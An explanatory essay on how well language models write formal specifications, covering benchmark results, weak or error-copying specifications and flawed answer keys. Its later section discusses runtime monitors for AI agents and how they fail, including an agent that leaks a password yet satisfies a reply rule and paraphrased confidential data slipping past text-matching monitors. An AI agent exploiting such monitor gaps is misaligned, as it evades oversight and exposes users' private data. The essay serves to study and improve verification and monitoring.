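Language models can now write far more proofs than human experts ever could, so it matters more whether they prove the right statements. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the proofs total 180 million lines.

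Software checks those lines, but a person still has to read what they prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee is that, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). This specification is useful partly because it is nearly the same for every library, so nobody has to work out what each one is for. But it doesn't require the output to be correct, so an image decoder that turned every file into a black picture could satisfy it.

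Proving that the picture is right requires a specification written for that decoder. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this view, but it is probably correct. On *AutoSpec*, a benchmark from November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73 per cent of 159 proof tasks. The researchers supplied the formal specifications and rejected any proof that altered them, so the score doesn't show whether the model could have written the specifications.

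### Four tests of a specification

One problem in HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 small programming problems, is to sort the elements of a list at positions divisible by three and leave the others where they are. Programmers count from position 0, so the list 5, 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 1, 2, 5. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies this with three conditions: the output has the same elements as the input, the elements at positions divisible by three are in order, and the elements at other positions stay the same.

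A model that writes this specification can make at least four kinds of error:

| Test | Example of an error that fails it |
|---|---|
| The specification parses | A missing bracket |
| It accepts correct results | It requires the whole list to be in order |
| It rejects wrong results | It omits the condition about having the same elements |
| It matches the intent | It counts from position 0, but the user meant the third, sixth and ninth elements |

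Without the condition about the same elements, the specification is true but too weak. Every correct program satisfies it, but so does one that overwrites every third element with zero and returns 0, 1, 2, 0.

Software can check by itself whether a specification parses. But to check whether it accepts correct results and rejects wrong ones, someone has to supply examples of both. If the specification counts from the wrong position and the person who writes the examples makes the same mistake, the specification can pass all of them and still not match what the user wanted.

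A specification can also classify every example correctly and still be useless. Most program specifications have a *precondition*, which states the inputs they cover and works like an environment assumption. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded all the inputs the program had to handle. Any program would therefore have satisfied the specification. They built this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

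### Weak specifications and copied errors

In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) asked models to insert assertions into correct programs. One example program merges overlapping intervals, which it must first sort by starting point. A weak assertion is that the number of intervals is at least zero, which is always true and would still hold if the program mistakenly sorted by end point. An assertion that the starting points are in order would expose the error.

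The largest model tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote assertions that were usually executable (90 per cent). On average, they scored 63 per cent for holding on correct runs but only 26 per cent for rejecting faulty versions of the program. These July results come from a small, open model far behind the current best, so they are better evidence of the kind of error to look for than of how often a leading model makes it.

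Newer models have a related problem when the program is faulty. In October, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models programming-contest problems along with C programs written by human contestants. Of the 1,403 programs in the full set, 903 were wrong, but the researchers did not tell the models which. A verifier then compared each program with the generated specification, which a wrong program should fail if the specification is faithful.

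| Model | Faithful specification | Specification that the wrong program passed | Specification did not parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 of 903 | 33 | 176 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 of 903 | 83 | 413 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 of 903 | 69 | 390 |

The remaining specifications made the program fail, but they either misdescribed the requirement or were too complicated to classify. About a quarter of each model's specifications were faithful. False passes were much rarer, but they are the dangerous cases, because they give the user a proof that a faulty program is correct. Of the 185 false passes, 111 came from specifications that repeated the program's error and 74 from specifications too weak to exclude it.

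A correct program from the same study shows how copying happens. The program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 to count the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and grows by a ring at each step. When GPT-5.5 received only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When the model also received the requirement, it defined the shape ring by ring, which is closer to the problem statement, and the verifier could not complete the proof. If the programmer had typed 2n(n + 1) + 1, which gives 13 cells instead of 5 for n = 2, a copied specification would have passed just as easily, so a high pass rate can be a bad sign.

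These scores probably understate what the models can do. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, and their automatic classification agreed only moderately with human judgement. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5, reasoning in ordinary language, distinguished correct programs from wrong ones with a balanced accuracy of 91 per cent (the average of its accuracy on each group). So the model apparently understood most of the requirements, and much of the difficulty was in turning them into formulas that a verifier could use.

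### Better models and faulty answer keys

The most favourable results come from the CLEVER benchmark, in which a model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. The best system in the original study did this for 3 of 161 problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026). Over three rounds of attempts, Opus 4.6 proved equivalence for 67 problems (42 per cent) but wrote a seemingly valid specification for 159 (99 per cent).

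Much of the gap was due to errors in the human-written specifications. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Another 13 problems had more than one reasonable reading. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports similar errors in another benchmark, VERINA, where AI provers showed that no program could satisfy 12 of the specifications.

The 99 per cent figure is probably too high, because the AI agents judged which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected the results. The 42 per cent figure is clearly too low. If people who write specifications for a benchmark get half of them wrong, a model can make some mistakes and still do better than they do.

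Difficult proofs can also distort scores. Yang and colleagues had six models, the newest from late 2025, write specifications, and then had a model try to prove that each specification accepted the correct examples. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28 per cent of its specifications passing every stage. But the best prover confirmed all the correct examples for only 30 per cent of specifications written by human experts. The low score for generated specifications may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of the proofs as to errors in the specifications.

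TLA+ is closer to the rules in a runtime monitor, because it describes how a system changes from step to step. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, June 2026) tested 30 models on writing TLA+ from comments in plain English. With the best prompts for each test, 27 per cent of attempts by 25 open models parsed, and 8.6 per cent passed a model checker. GPT-5, a 2025 model, wrote 26 specifications that all parsed, and seven of them passed the model checker.

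We can learn little from these numbers about whether the specifications say what was meant. With three of the four kinds of prompt, none of the open models' specifications passed, and the researchers attribute at least 97 per cent of those failures to set-up faults such as missing files. A pass is also weak evidence, because a specification of a system that does almost nothing could pass.

None of these studies had the newest models write specifications. Nair and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 69 and 96 per cent of its attempts passed Lean's basic checks of form, depending on the benchmark and the set-up. The *AutoSpec* benchmark included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but only as provers.

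### Wrong programs, second versions and questions

The simplest remedy is to test specifications against examples. Yang and colleagues had an average of 756 correct examples for each problem but only ten wrong ones, which they made by mutating the reference programs. The wrong examples are more useful for finding weak specifications, because a specification that accepts everything passes every correct example.

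To create training data, Le-Anh and colleagues introduced plausible one-line mistakes into programs and kept the faulty versions that passed some tests but failed others. A teacher model then wrote assertions, which entered the training data only if they held on every correct run and rejected at least 90 per cent of the faulty programs they could have caught. After training on this data, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score for rejecting faulty programs rose from 26 to 68 per cent, and its score for holding on correct runs rose from 63 to 81 per cent. Many of its assertions were still wrong or weak.

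Letting a model revise its specification after seeing the verifier's result is less reliable. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a method that combined revision with a separate look at the requirement raised the share of faithful specifications for wrong programs from 25 to 29 per cent. GPT-5.5 did best after one revision and got worse with further revisions. The verifier should report a failure when the program is wrong, so a model that keeps revising to eliminate the failure may remove the part of the specification that was right.

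Another approach is to write the specification twice and compare the versions. Sosso and colleagues had Claude write a specification for every reasonable reading of 105 problems. It produced 290 specifications, and only 15 matched the human version. A mismatch means that someone should check the versions, but it doesn't show which one is right. Versions that match can also both be wrong. They may share a misreading, or no program may be able to satisfy either one, which makes them logically equivalent.

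A second version can also be a program. In Paltenghi and Chandra's *AfterVibe* (2026), a study at Meta, one AI agent extracts a plain-English specification from a programmer's session with a coding assistant. A second agent, which has not seen the original code, rebuilds the program from that specification. In one case, the program rebuilt from a human-written summary treated a failed read and a failed deletion as the same, because the summary didn't distinguish them. The extracted specification did, and the program rebuilt from it handled the distinction correctly. Across 72 projects, the rebuilt programs scored 5.06 out of 6 on average. But this method measures how well the specification describes what the programmer accepted, so if the programmer overlooked a hazard, the rebuilt program can fail to handle it and still score well.

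Only the user can settle some differences. For the sorting problem, software could ask, "Should 5, 1, 2, 3 become 3, 1, 2, 5?" A user who meant the third, sixth and ninth elements would say no, without reading a formula. PICK, the tool that has people judge traces, works this way.

### What counts as "confirmed" or "private"?

Rules are harder to write when their terms have no exact definition. This is common in rules for AI agents, which use a language model to take actions such as sending e-mail or deleting files. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) propose logging these actions as events and using a runtime monitor to check the log against rules. The essay describes several ways such a rule can go wrong, but contains no experiments.

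Suppose an agent may delete a file only if the user has confirmed it. The obvious formula is

□( delete → once confirmed )

Like Mars Polar Lander's touchdown rule, this formula makes the error of counting an old signal forever. If a user confirms one deletion on Monday, the formula treats every deletion for the rest of the week as confirmed. Barke and Murali list a stricter rule that gives each confirmation request its own single-use code, which the agent must present to act. This rule still depends on what the user saw. If the request said "clean up old drafts" and the folder also contained a signed contract, the user has given a valid code for a deletion they didn't intend.

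"Private" is harder to specify. One rule on their list forbids sending outside the organisation anything that derives from a source labelled confidential. If an agent reads a salary list and writes "Anna earns more than Ben," a monitor that searches for copied text will miss it. A monitor that treats everything the agent writes after reading the list as confidential will block harmless messages, such as a lunch invitation. Both monitors also depend on someone having labelled the list confidential.

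The alternative is to have another language model judge whether a message contains private information, but then the monitor makes mistakes even if its formula is correct. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages contain private information, and the judge misclassifies 1 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The monitor then stops 99 private messages and 99 harmless ones, so half of its alarms are false, and it still misses one private message.

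Even the log can be ambiguous. Suppose a rule says that no agent may take control of a file that another still holds, and an agent hands its file to a helper. The same run satisfies the rule if the log records the release before the helper starts, but violates it if the log records the release after the helper finishes.

A rule about whom an agent may reply to doesn't restrict what it does before replying. In one of Barke and Murali's examples, an agent reads a message, leaks a password and then replies correctly, which satisfies the rule. They suggest forbidding everything except a list of permitted actions. This is safer, because forgetting to list an action blocks something harmless instead of permitting something harmful. But the agent could still leak the password by putting it in its reply, since replying is permitted.

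Barke and Murali also propose learning better specifications from records of what agents did. This could work well for violations that somebody notices. But the password leak violated no rule, so software that learns only from the monitor's alarms would classify that run as good behaviour. Learning from records could also repeat the problem with the faulty C programs. If an agent often breaks a rule and software adjusts the rule to fit the records, the new rule may permit the behaviour the original was supposed to stop.

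### From programs to brakes

Almost all of these scores are for specifications of programs, and they may not carry over to a monitor in a car or aircraft. A contest problem states everything the program has to do, and anyone can run the program thousands of times to produce examples, but there are far fewer recordings of collisions. Wang and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to requirements with complex assumptions about the environment.

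The most relevant research translates English sentences into temporal logic. Wang and colleagues cite three such studies from 2023 and 2025, one of them on signal temporal logic, all using models that are now old. Even a perfect translation would preserve any omission in the English rule, such as a braking rule's failure to account for oncoming vans.

A language model might well mention the van if an engineer asked what the rule leaves out. Models are trained on many accounts of road accidents, and listing possible hazards is easier than writing a correct formula. But none of the benchmarks above tests whether models can find such omissions. A useful test would give models the original requirements from cases such as Qantas flight 72, with the aircraft's name and the accident removed, and count how often they raise the case of a sensor failing twice, 1.2 seconds apart. The result would be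 hard to interpret, since the accident report is probably in the models' training data.
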